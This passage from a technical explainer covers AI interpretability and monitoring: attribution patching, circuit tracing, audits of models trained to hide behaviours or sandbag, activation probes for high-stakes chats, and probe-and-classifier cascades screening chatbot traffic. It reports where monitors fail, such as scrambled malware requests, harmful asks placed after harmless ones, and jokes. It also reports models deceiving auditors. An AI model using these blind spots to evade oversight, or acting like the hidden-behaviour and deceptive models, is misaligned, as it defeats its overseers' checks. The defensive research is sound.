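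Kramár and colleagues use the estimate as the first stage of a cascade. They rank the components by the size of their estimates, then patch them one at a time from the top. A component that ranks too low may never get an exact check, so they focused on these misses and found two common causes.

The first is saturation. A gradient gives a curve's slope at one point, and some curves in the network are almost flat at one point and steep further along. Attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each earlier token, behave this way. When only one token's matching score varies, its weight follows a sigmoid curve, 1/(1 + e^−x), which levels off near 0 and 1. Moving the input from 8 to 0 lowers the sigmoid from 0.9997 to 0.5, a change of about 0.50. But the gradient at 8 is only 0.000335, so multiplying it by the distance of 8 gives an estimated change of about 0.003, nearly 200 times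 too small. For a move from 0 to 8, the gradient of 0.25 gives an estimate of 2.0, which is four times too large, but an exact check would correct this overestimate.

To fix saturation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, the estimate then starts from the true change of 0.50. The correction applies to queries and keys, the numbers the model compares to decide where to attend. Correcting all of them together takes less compute than two extra runs.

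The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output along several paths, some raising the loss and others lowering it. Suppose one path contributes +1.00 and another −0.98, for a true effect of 0.02. If the gradient overstates the second path's contribution by 2%, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.9996 = 0.0004, one-fiftieth of the true effect. Even an effect of 0.02 could rank near the top among billions of components.

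The correction, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer of the network, blocking the gradient through that layer. Suppose the network has ten layers and the second path runs through layer 7. Blocking layer 7 leaves only the first path, so the estimate is 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.0004. GradDrop adds the absolute values and divides by nine, one less than the number of layers, to get 0.11. This estimate is more than five times the true effect, but it ranks the component high enough for an exact check.

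AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections. Kramár and colleagues examined the three largest misses that GradDrop had corrected. For two of them, the direct effect on the output was 5 and 12 times the total effect, so other paths must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation was between indirect paths.

### How many runs the ranking saves

The researchers tested the method on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. The alternatives included patching components one by one in random order, and patching whole blocks of components before searching within the blocks that had the largest effects.

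Plain attribution patching needed far fewer runs than the alternatives, and the corrections reduced the number further. The method worked only somewhat less well on two unrelated pieces of text than on carefully matched prompts. GradDrop helped most on single pairs of prompts. Cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, so averaging over 100 or more pairs removes much of it, and GradDrop's extra backward passes may then not be worth the compute.

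These tests measure agreement with activation patching, which can miss important components. If later parts of the network compensate for a swap, the output barely changes even though the component normally contributes heavily to it. Performance also looked notably worse on one task when the researchers patched in the direction of the Eiffel Tower example, and they had no satisfactory explanation. They did not test models larger than 12 billion parameters.

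### Limiting what the ranking may have missed

After checking the top 1,024 components, say, a researcher still doesn't know whether an important one is further down. Kramár and colleagues estimate this from random subsets:

1. Put each component in a subset with a small probability, such as 1%, swap the whole subset in one run, and record the effect. Repeat this with many subsets.
2. For each unchecked component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of those with it.
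3. Use a statistical test to find the largest true effect that is still compatible with this difference at the chosen level of confidence.
4. Take the highest of these limits as the limit for all unchecked components.

Suppose there are 10,000 runs and the effects of the subsets have a standard deviation of 0.2. Each component is in about 100 subsets, so the difference in step 2 has a standard error of about 0.02. If the difference is 0.01 for some component, the researcher can be 95% confident that its effect is below about 0.043. But with a million unchecked components, chance alone will produce a difference of about five standard errors for at least one of them, so the limit for the whole group will be about 0.13. Halving that limit takes four times as many runs.

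In one test that Kramár and colleagues illustrate, the limit settled reasonably early near the largest missed component. In another, which had no large miss, the limit kept falling as they added runs.

Swapping random subsets of components is similar to reading a random sample of outputs that a detector has passed, except that each run tests many components together. This works only if the components' effects roughly add up. If two components do the same job and either is enough, swapping one of them changes nothing. A random subset that includes each component with 1% probability contains both in only about one of every 10,000 runs, so a reviewer would probably conclude from the test that neither matters.

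### Cutting a graph down to a readable size

Even a correct ranking of neurons can be hard for a person to use, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, instead describes a model's computation in terms of features. A feature is a pattern of activation that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or rhyming words. The researchers find features by training a second network to imitate part of the model with only a few features active at a time.

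For each prompt, a program builds an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible next tokens, and "error nodes" for whatever the imitation fails to reproduce. Its edges show how much one node contributes to another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program prunes the graph before anyone reads it.

The program scores each node by its influence on the output. It scales the inputs to every node so that they add up to 1, multiplies the shares along each path to the output, and adds up the products. For example, if a "Texas" feature supplies 30% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 50% of the input to the output, that path adds 0.15 to the "Texas" feature's influence. One version of the calculation ignores the signs of the contributions, so paths of +1.00 and −0.98 would add together instead of nearly canceling.

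By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues give these figures:

| Influence threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
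| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the inputs to important nodes that the pruned graph still accounts for. Pruning from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 0.17, and removing another 28 nodes lowers it by a further 0.12. The researchers chose the default pruning level by hand to keep graphs readable. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and people then group related features by hand.

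A graph describes an imitation of the model, so the researchers also suppressed features in the real model and measured the effects. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A feature's influence in the graph also predicted its effect on the output much better than its activation strength did.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that their published examples are successes. In one, the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph includes features for Texas, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

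Some of the failures would matter to a reviewer looking for faults. The method takes the model's attention as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt and not another. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model determined that this option was correct. The graph also omits inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can cause an error. Features for "can't answer" are normally suppressed when the model recognises a name, and wrongly suppressing them can lead it to invent an answer.

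When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model had refused. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual inputs like this, so the graphs may be least complete where a reviewer most needs them.

### Rankings that barely depend on the model

Researchers in image recognition had found a more serious problem with importance measures. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision, and many methods compute it from gradients. The highlighted areas often look sensible, but this doesn't show that the map reflects what the classifier learned.

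*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the saliency maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't help find faults in the trained network. A second test compares maps from networks trained on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones. For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods produced very similar maps in both cases. Only two of the methods fully passed both tests, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among those that failed.

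*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. If an image contains only one object, any reasonable map will highlight it, whatever the weights are. When the paper used images with two objects, only one of which determined the right label, both ordinary gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed, which reversed some of the earlier findings. The result also depends on the similarity measure. The 2023 review notes that some numerical measures distinguished between maps that looked nearly the same to people.

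The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows what the correct saliency map is. Attribution patching is easier to check, since a researcher can patch any component and compare the true effect with the estimate. But the random-weight test and patching only check whether a score reflects the network's computation. A different test is needed to show whether a high score helps anyone find a fault.

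### Looking for faults that someone planted

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

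With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. One tool could give it a list of features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates activations into features. The tool ran the model on 50 general prompts, kept the 50 most active features at each token, and discarded lists that didn't share a theme. It helped little on any type of model. Tools that needed no access to the model's internals did best. The most successful one used another AI to write many varied text openings for the model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

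The ranking may be only partly to blame for the failure. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce useful evidence that the investigator ignores, can't separate from noise, or doesn't turn into a correct guess. A more capable investigator might do better. The tool also ranked features by activation, a convenient measure that Ameisen and colleagues found to be a poorer guide to a feature's effect than influence. The result is therefore stronger evidence against ranking by activation than against causal rankings in general.

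*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team trained models to hide some of their abilities and another tried to identify those models. The second team didn't use sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too long. When the researchers tried them afterwards, some of the most active features in the altered models looked suspicious. But the researchers disagreed about whether seeing these features would have helped the team, since similar-looking features might also have led it to accuse a normal model.

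Rankings have done better when researchers could compare a faulty model with an earlier version. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes work at OpenAI on models that began to behave badly more generally after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers first selected the features whose activation changed most with the training. Among those whose activation had risen most, they found several related to badly behaved characters, and confirmed by intervention that these contributed to the bad behaviour.

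A later post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that had fallen most. Several were related to a helpful assistant and contributed to good behaviour. Anyone who inspected only the largest increases would have missed them. In the sandbagging contest, the second team had no earlier version for this kind of comparison.

Reviewers can also use features to choose which outputs to check. *ObserverBench* (2026) used a programming benchmark to simulate a reviewer who could check 2% of outputs when 1% were attacks. A probe on the raw activations let 2.05 attacks through on average, while one that used 127 features let through 4.67. A third probe, which used a full set of activations rebuilt from the features, did no better, at 4.79. This suggests that converting the activations into features lost some useful information. *ObserverBench* limits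 its claim to the one model, layer and task it tested.

### When the average hides the fault

A component's measured importance can also differ from its risk because researchers usually average effects over many inputs. Suppose a component changes the loss by 5 on one input in 10,000 and has no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.0005, one-twentieth that of a component that changes the loss by 0.01 on every input. Yet the first component might make a coding assistant insert a security flaw whenever a certain company's name appears in the input, while the second might help with punctuation.

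Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives little weight to a component that matters on only one prompt. They saw a few cases of components that responded only to one particular name. Their tests averaged over at most 120 pairs of prompts. A random sample of 100 inputs has a 99% chance of missing a trigger that occurs once in 10,000, in which case a component that responds only to that trigger has no measured effect. A sample needs about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including the trigger.

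Attribution patching would make a sample of that size feasible because it takes three passes per input. An operator could then rank components by their largest effect on any input instead of their average effect. This would move the dangerous component up the list, but it would also move up every harmless component that handles a rare name, a foreign word or an odd file format. A sample of ordinary traffic will also miss any trigger that an attacker has kept secret.

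High importance is also a poor sign of danger for components that the model always relies on. When Ameisen and colleagues drew simplified diagrams of arithmetic, they left out features for "this is a math problem", which the model needs but which tell a reader little. A reviewer with time to inspect 50 components could easily inspect only features like these.

An operator who already has a harmful output can patch on the input that produced it instead of averaging over many inputs. If the coding assistant has inserted a flaw, the operator can use the same request with a different company name as the reference prompt and rank the components by their effect on the flawed line. The component with an average effect of 0.0005 would then score 5.

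## Picking out high-stakes conversations with activation probes

An operator can also use a model's activations to choose which conversations to check. Each conversation then needs a single score that covers all of its words. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where the model's output or actions could have serious real-world consequences. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for medical or investment advice.

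The researchers probed Meta's Llama-3.3-70B using its activations at layer 31 of 80. They chose this layer by testing probes at different layers on held-out training data.

### From word scores to one score

At each token *s*, a simple probe multiplies the activations $a_s$ by learned weights θ to get a token score, $z_s = \theta \cdot a_s$. It then combines the scores of all *S* tokens into one number, which a sigmoid converts to a value between 0 and 1.

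The table applies four ways of combining the scores to an invented conversation of 100 tokens. Five tokens in the middle contain a dangerous request and score 6 each, and the other 95 score −1 each.

| Method | Formula | Combined score | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{S}\sum_s z_s$ | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| Maximum | $\max_s z_s$ | 6 | 0.998 |
| Last token | $z_S$ | −1 | 0.27 |
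| Attention | $\sum_s w_s z_s$ | 4.2 | 0.985 |

The attention probe learns a second set of weights, $\theta_q$, which determine how much each token counts:

$$w_s = \frac{e^{q_s}}{\sum_t e^{q_t}}, \qquad q_s = \theta_q \cdot a_s$$

In the example, *q* is 4 for the five dangerous tokens and 0 for the rest, so those five get 74% of the weight.

Averaging the token scores dilutes the request, and using only the last token's score misses it. But a method that responds to a few words can also raise false alarms. If only "emergency" scored 6, with a *q* of 4, in a harmless 20-token message, all four methods would give the same results as in the table. The researchers' attention probe made this kind of mistake with a message about using "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery. It rated the message as high-stakes, then changed its rating when "emergency" was removed.

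A probe can also give harmless words more weight than dangerous ones. In a message about a jammer, "jammer" had a high token score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and rated the message low-stakes.

The attention probe did best on the development data. The mean probe came close, as did a "softmax" probe, which gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. The last-token probe did consistently badly, and McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Taking the maximum score, as the entity probes described earlier do for short names, came close to the best methods only on doctor-patient conversations.

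### Invented training data and outside tests

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples. It first invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, while another teacher's students lose interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, keeping the two messages as similar as possible. The messages varied in language, tone and length.

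GPT-4o also rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed messages that it rated 4 to 7 or was unsure how to rate. They also removed messages containing the most telltale words, such as "crisis" or "minor", because a classifier that only counted words was 88.9% accurate on the training data. On the outside tests, a similar word-counting classifier did far worse than the attention probe, so the probe evidently uses more than vocabulary.

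The six test sets came from other sources. GPT-4o labelled them in the same way. The researchers again dropped ambiguous cases, then balanced each set so that half its items were high-stakes. To check the labels, they rated about 20 items per set themselves, with two people rating each item.

| Test set | Contents | Items | Raters agreeing with GPT-4o | Raters agreeing with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
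| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations, some with harmful requests | 2,984 | 89% | 80% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 | 75% | 58% |
| ToolACE | AI-written conversations in which a model uses tools | 734 | 87% | 79% |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 93% | 85% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 92% | 85% |
| MTS Dialog | Doctor–patient conversations | 86 | 84% | 78% |

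The human raters agreed with GPT-4o more often than with each other, so its labels are at least a reasonable consensus. But the raters were the paper's main contributors, and they rated only items that GPT-4o had classified as clear.

### What the probes detected

The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on the six sets, similar to that of separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that read each conversation and judged its stakes. The best language-model monitor was Llama-3.3-70B itself, prompted to do the same, with an AUROC of 0.929 (another table in the paper lists 0.970). The probe adds about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token to the model's own computation, roughly a millionth of what an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs.

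Probes compare less favourably with language-model monitors at a low false-positive rate. When only 1% of low-stakes conversations could be flagged, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. Using McKenzie and colleagues' data, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, similarly found that a monitor can rank conversations well but still miss many high-stakes ones at a fixed threshold. A monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text had an AUROC of 0.957, but it detected only 64% of high-stakes cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

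McKenzie and colleagues took probes trained on the synthetic data and trained them further on examples from the intended setting, drawn from the development portions of four test sets. As few as 32 examples improved the probes noticeably, and with more examples the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers did not give the language-model monitors the same extra training, which might have improved them as well.

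Half of the added examples were high-stakes, which would be hard to arrange if such conversations were rare. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were high-stakes, an operator would have to label about 16,000 random ones to find 16. Searching only the conversations the probe had flagged would be much faster, but it would find only examples the probe already detects.

Later attempts to rebuild the probes had mixed results. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) used another model, Gemma-3-27B, and new training conversations written by four other language models. With 590 training examples, the average AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 on three of the original test sets and 0.82 on ToolACE. With only 80 examples, these scores were at most about 0.03 lower. But the prompts used to generate the training conversations described the kinds of conversation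 in the tests. When the prompts explained only the general idea of high stakes, the average AUROC over the four sets was between 0.84 and 0.90.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) report that an attention probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of only 0.755 on the Anthropic conversations, compared with about 0.96 in the original study. They suggest that the smaller model caused the drop, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because McKenzie and colleagues' own probe on the same model averaged 0.887 over all six sets. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer training examples and ignored the markers that separate turns. As in the original study, probes that used every token did better than those that used only the last.

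### When high-stakes conversations are rare

Half the conversations in the test sets were high-stakes, which makes the flags look far more reliable than they would be in ordinary traffic. Suppose instead that 1 conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, so 100,000 conversations include 100 high-stakes ones. The probe flags 43 of those, along with 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 conversations. Only about 4% of the 1,042 flags are correct.

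The general formula for precision, the share of flags that are right, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

where π is the base rate. As *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out, precision therefore depends on where an operator uses a detector as well as on the detector itself.

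| Share of conversations that are high-stakes | Precision of the probe | Precision of the best language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% |
| 10% | 83% | 86% |
| 1% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 5% |

The true share of high-stakes conversations depends on the service. People often ask chatbots about their health or money, so it could be well above 1 in 1,000 for a general chatbot. Even at 1 in 1,000, the flagged conversations are about 41 times as likely as a random one to be high-stakes, so they are worth a second check, though they are a poor basis for blocking users automatically.

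The better monitor barely improves precision at low base rates because it has the same false-positive rate. For half of the flags to be right at 1 in 1,000, the probe would have to keep its 43% detection rate with a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. It would also take a lot of data to set such a threshold. Gao gives a formula for the minimum number of independent harmless cases an operator needs to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate will stay below a limit α:

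$$m \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - \alpha)}$$

A limit of 1% requires 299 cases, and a limit of 0.043% requires about 7,000. The six test sets together have about 3,200 low-stakes items. MTS Dialog has only 43, so a single false alarm there makes the rate 2.3%.

The false-positive rate can also change when the mix of harmless conversations changes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a related task, detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. At a threshold meant to catch most attacks, one detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless records but 39% of harmless ones chosen to be hard to classify. Its AUROC was 0.879. If 1 record in 1,000 were an attack, an estimated 0.4% of the records it flagged would be attacks.

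McKenzie and colleagues' 1% rate comes from conversations that GPT-4o labelled clearly low-stakes. Real traffic also includes ambiguous conversations, which they removed, and a threshold set on the clear cases would probably flag more than 1% of the ambiguous ones.

Rechecking a conversation as it grows also adds false alarms. If each check has a 1% false-positive rate and the errors are independent, ten checks would flag nearly 10% of harmless conversations at least once.

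### Which scores to send to a larger monitor

McKenzie and colleagues also tested a cascade of a probe and a larger language-model monitor. It sends the middle *k*% of probe scores to the monitor, in four steps:

1. Rank all conversations by probe score.
2. Select those between the (50 − *k*/2)th and (50 + *k*/2)th percentiles. With 100 conversations and *k* = 20, these are the 20 nearest the middle of the ranking.
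3. Have the larger monitor score the selected conversations.
4. Average its score with the probe's, and keep the probe's score for every other conversation.

A conversation with a probe score of 0.4 and a monitor score of 0.9 gets a combined score of 0.65. The rule treats the median probe score as the point where the probe is least certain. The researchers chose the median over 0.5 because the probes were poorly calibrated and mostly underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's ratings.

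On the balanced test sets, this cascade did better than the probe or the larger monitor alone for most monitors. Sending 40% of conversations to a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B gave about the same AUROC as sending all of them. The cascade did not improve on the strongest monitor's best performance, but it came close with much less computation. Selecting conversations with middle scores worked more consistently than selecting those with the highest or lowest scores.

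That result depends on the balance of the test sets. When half of the conversations are high-stakes, the two groups' scores overlap roughly around the median, so a second opinion on conversations near it can correct many mistakes. When 99.9% are low-stakes, the median is in the middle of the low-stakes scores. An operator who acts on the highest 1% of scores is least certain near the 99th percentile rather than the median.

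If the larger monitor can read 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations in the earlier example, the 1,000 with the highest scores would include just over 40 of the 100 high-stakes ones. A random 1,000 would include one on average, and the middle 1,000 by score would probably include fewer. If scores for high-stakes and other conversations follow bell curves of equal width, with the overlap implied by an AUROC of 0.916, the middle 1,000 would include an average of about one high-stakes conversation per seven batches of 100,000.

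McKenzie and colleagues say in an appendix that they would not recommend their middle rule for a deployed system, where a high-stakes rating would normally lead to further checks. Sending the highest-scoring conversations to the larger monitor suits that purpose because the monitor can clear the many false alarms. The monitor's score should then replace the probe's score instead of being averaged with it. Averaging a mistaken probe score of 0.98 with a correct monitor score of 0.02 gives 0.50, which still looks suspicious.

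Neither rule catches a high-stakes conversation that the probe confidently scores low. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the same test data. A user asked how to damage someone's car, and the chatbot explained how to puncture a tyre. A probe on a small Llama model scored the conversation near zero. In a batch of 128, its score was only the 100th closest to the median, so a rule that sent the closest 20% did not send it. A rule that sent the highest scores would have missed it too.

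In McKenzie and colleagues' hand-written examples, the probe scored a request for instructions on harassing people lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. The probe also failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering", and jokes sometimes lowered the score of serious content.

Pona and colleagues propose a different way to choose what the larger monitor reads. For conversations whose correct labels are known, they calculate

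$$\text{value of a second opinion} = P_{\text{monitor}}(\text{correct label}) - P_{\text{probe}}(\text{correct label})$$

and train a second probe to predict this number from the activations. For the car conversation, the value was about 1, and the second probe sent it to the larger monitor. In another case, the first probe correctly gave a wrist scan report a score of 0.05, but the larger monitor wrongly rated the report as high-stakes. The value was −0.95, and the second probe kept the report back, although the middle rule would have sent it.

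Choosing conversations by predicted value is close to ranking by review value, because it accounts for whether the check would help. When the larger monitor read 35% of each batch, this method gave an AUROC 3.8 percentage points higher than the middle rule. These test sets were also balanced, so the gain may be a different size on ordinary traffic. The second probe uses the same activations as the first and needs labelled examples of the first one's mistakes, so it may miss a type of failure that appears in neither the activations nor the examples.

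### A high-stakes conversation may contain no error

An answer to a question about a drug overdose is high-stakes even if it is correct. In the formula for review value, the probe therefore helps estimate *s*, the size of the loss, but provides little information about *p*, the probability that something is wrong. If 1 in 20 high-stakes conversations contained a serious error, the 1,042 flags in the earlier example would include about two such errors, plus any among the false alarms, and a reviewer would have to read the answers to find them.

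In a post introducing their paper, McKenzie and colleagues say high stakes are "closely related to risk" because the possible consequences are large and because high stakes often come with pressure, which can make language models more deceptive. Their data only partly support the second reason. They compared GPT-4o's stakes ratings with measures of deception by Llama-3.3-70B in several sets of test scenarios. Deception rose with the stakes in two kinds of scenario and showed no clear relation to them in two others. In a fifth, where the model could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor, deception fell as the stakes rose. The paper calls these results very unclear.

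The stakes of a conversation may not be visible in its text. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that supplies trading information for a financial company. Looking up a stock price seems routine, but a wrong price could be costly to the company. Cases like this caused many missed detections on the ToolACE dataset, where Checkervarty's rebuilt probes also did worst.

On social media posts about mental health, the probes did worse than nearly all the language-model monitors. The probes often flagged very short messages such as "What's the schedule?" They could also misclassify posts that mentioned suicidal thoughts alongside polite or hopeful remarks.

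Estimating the probability of harm requires a separate detector. Checkervarty trained probes to recognise replies that could injure someone if the user followed them. Three of the test sets paired each prompt with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that only recognised dangerous topics would score 0.5. Checkervarty's probes averaged 0.93 to 0.97 on these sets. Multiplying a harm score by a stakes score would come closer to an estimate of risk, if both were reasonably calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues also suggest combining stakes probes with probes for deception and other errors, but did not test a combination.

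## Two-stage screening of chatbot traffic at Anthropic and Google

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google each described how it uses activation probes to screen the traffic of a commercial chatbot. Anthropic's system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's screens for requests to carry out cyberattacks. In both systems, the probe's score estimates how likely a text is to be harmful in one narrow field. The reviewer is a language model, and no person reads the text before the system blocks it or lets it through.

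### From refusing to escalating

Anthropic's first version, from 2025, used two language models called Constitutional Classifiers, one to screen every prompt and the other to screen every answer. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the chatbot may do. The rules allow it to help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making restricted chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version added 23.7% to the chatbot's computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%.

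Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the prompt because some answers look harmless until one knows what the user asked. This classifier needed 50% more compute than the pair, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it.

When one classifier checks all traffic and its decision is final, every false alarm means a user gets no answer, so the operator has to set a high threshold. In the new design, the small classifier only selects which exchanges the large one will check, so a false alarm just takes a little computing time. The operator can therefore set a low threshold and use a weaker model for the small classifier.

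An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives the cost of such a cascade as

$$\text{cost} = \text{cost of first stage} + \text{share escalated} \times \text{cost of second stage}$$

Anthropic's small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If running the large classifier on all traffic costs 1, the two stages together cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that because it runs on all traffic. Halving the number of escalations would save only about 12% of the total.

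The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but a newer second-stage model and better software had already cut computation by a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself. The arithmetic above suggests 2.3, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Replacing the first stage with a probe

A probe takes very little compute to run, even when it reads every layer of the model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on a model with 27 billion parameters, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

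If the first stage requires no extra compute, the system's relative compute use equals the share of traffic escalated. At 10% escalation, it would fall from 0.43 to 0.10. When Anthropic ran the final system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated only about 5.5%, which lowers the figure to 0.055. This is about an eighth of 0.43, matching the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system uses less than 1/40 of the compute of the single exchange classifier, partly because its second-stage model is newer.

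| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Share of real queries refused | Serious weaknesses found in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

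Out of 100,000 queries, the probe escalates about 5,500 to the second stage. The second stage clears more than 99% of these, and the system refuses about 50. If the probe refused queries itself at the same threshold, it would block about 5.5% of all queries.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% published in 2025. But the two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one. The last step raised the rate by nearly 40%, from 0.036% to 0.050%, while reducing the computation needed. These rates cover all refused queries, and the paper doesn't report how many of them were harmful.

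The probe scores the exchange while the chatbot is writing, and one high score is enough to escalate it. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger escalation. Its training labels apply to whole exchanges, so if two exchanges began with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turned harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe rated most harmful, so that it could rate a harmless opening as harmless and still flag harmful text later.

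For escalated exchanges, the system combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \times z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \times z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Here *z* is the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so 0 means an even chance. If the probe gives +3 and the classifier gives −5, the combined score is −0.6, or a 35% chance of harm. Averaging can leave a conversation looking suspicious after the larger monitor has cleared it, as noted in the previous section. This is less of a problem if the operator chooses the refusal threshold for the combined score, as the researchers did when they compared classifiers.

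They made that comparison on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe alone did almost as well as the large classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two together missed fewer attacks than either alone. The researchers chose the weights for combining them using the same data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

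### What the attack tests measured

The last column of the table comes from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic gave participants eight questions about weapons and access to the protected chatbot. It offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the chatbot to answer all the questions in detail. Language models graded each answer against a list of key points. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards, and a method counted as a serious weakness if it succeeded on more than five questions.

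Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight questions. Determined adversaries still sometimes get past such systems, as experts outside the bounty programme did with the earlier two-classifier cascade.

One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to establish Cunningham and colleagues' claim that the final system is the most robust of the four. If it were as easy to break as the earlier cascade, that many attempts would produce 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the much higher rate of the original design, the chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they weren't, since each participant made many. The researchers also changed the rewards and four of the questions between campaigns, and the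 systems protected different chatbots.

The tests are better evidence that the large cost saving did not make the system much easier to break. If the rate of serious weaknesses had increased tenfold, for example, the tests would have found about 17.

### Google's two thresholds

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models. The probes read only the user's input. The harmful requests they are meant to detect are hard to pick out because they resemble ordinary questions from programmers and security staff.

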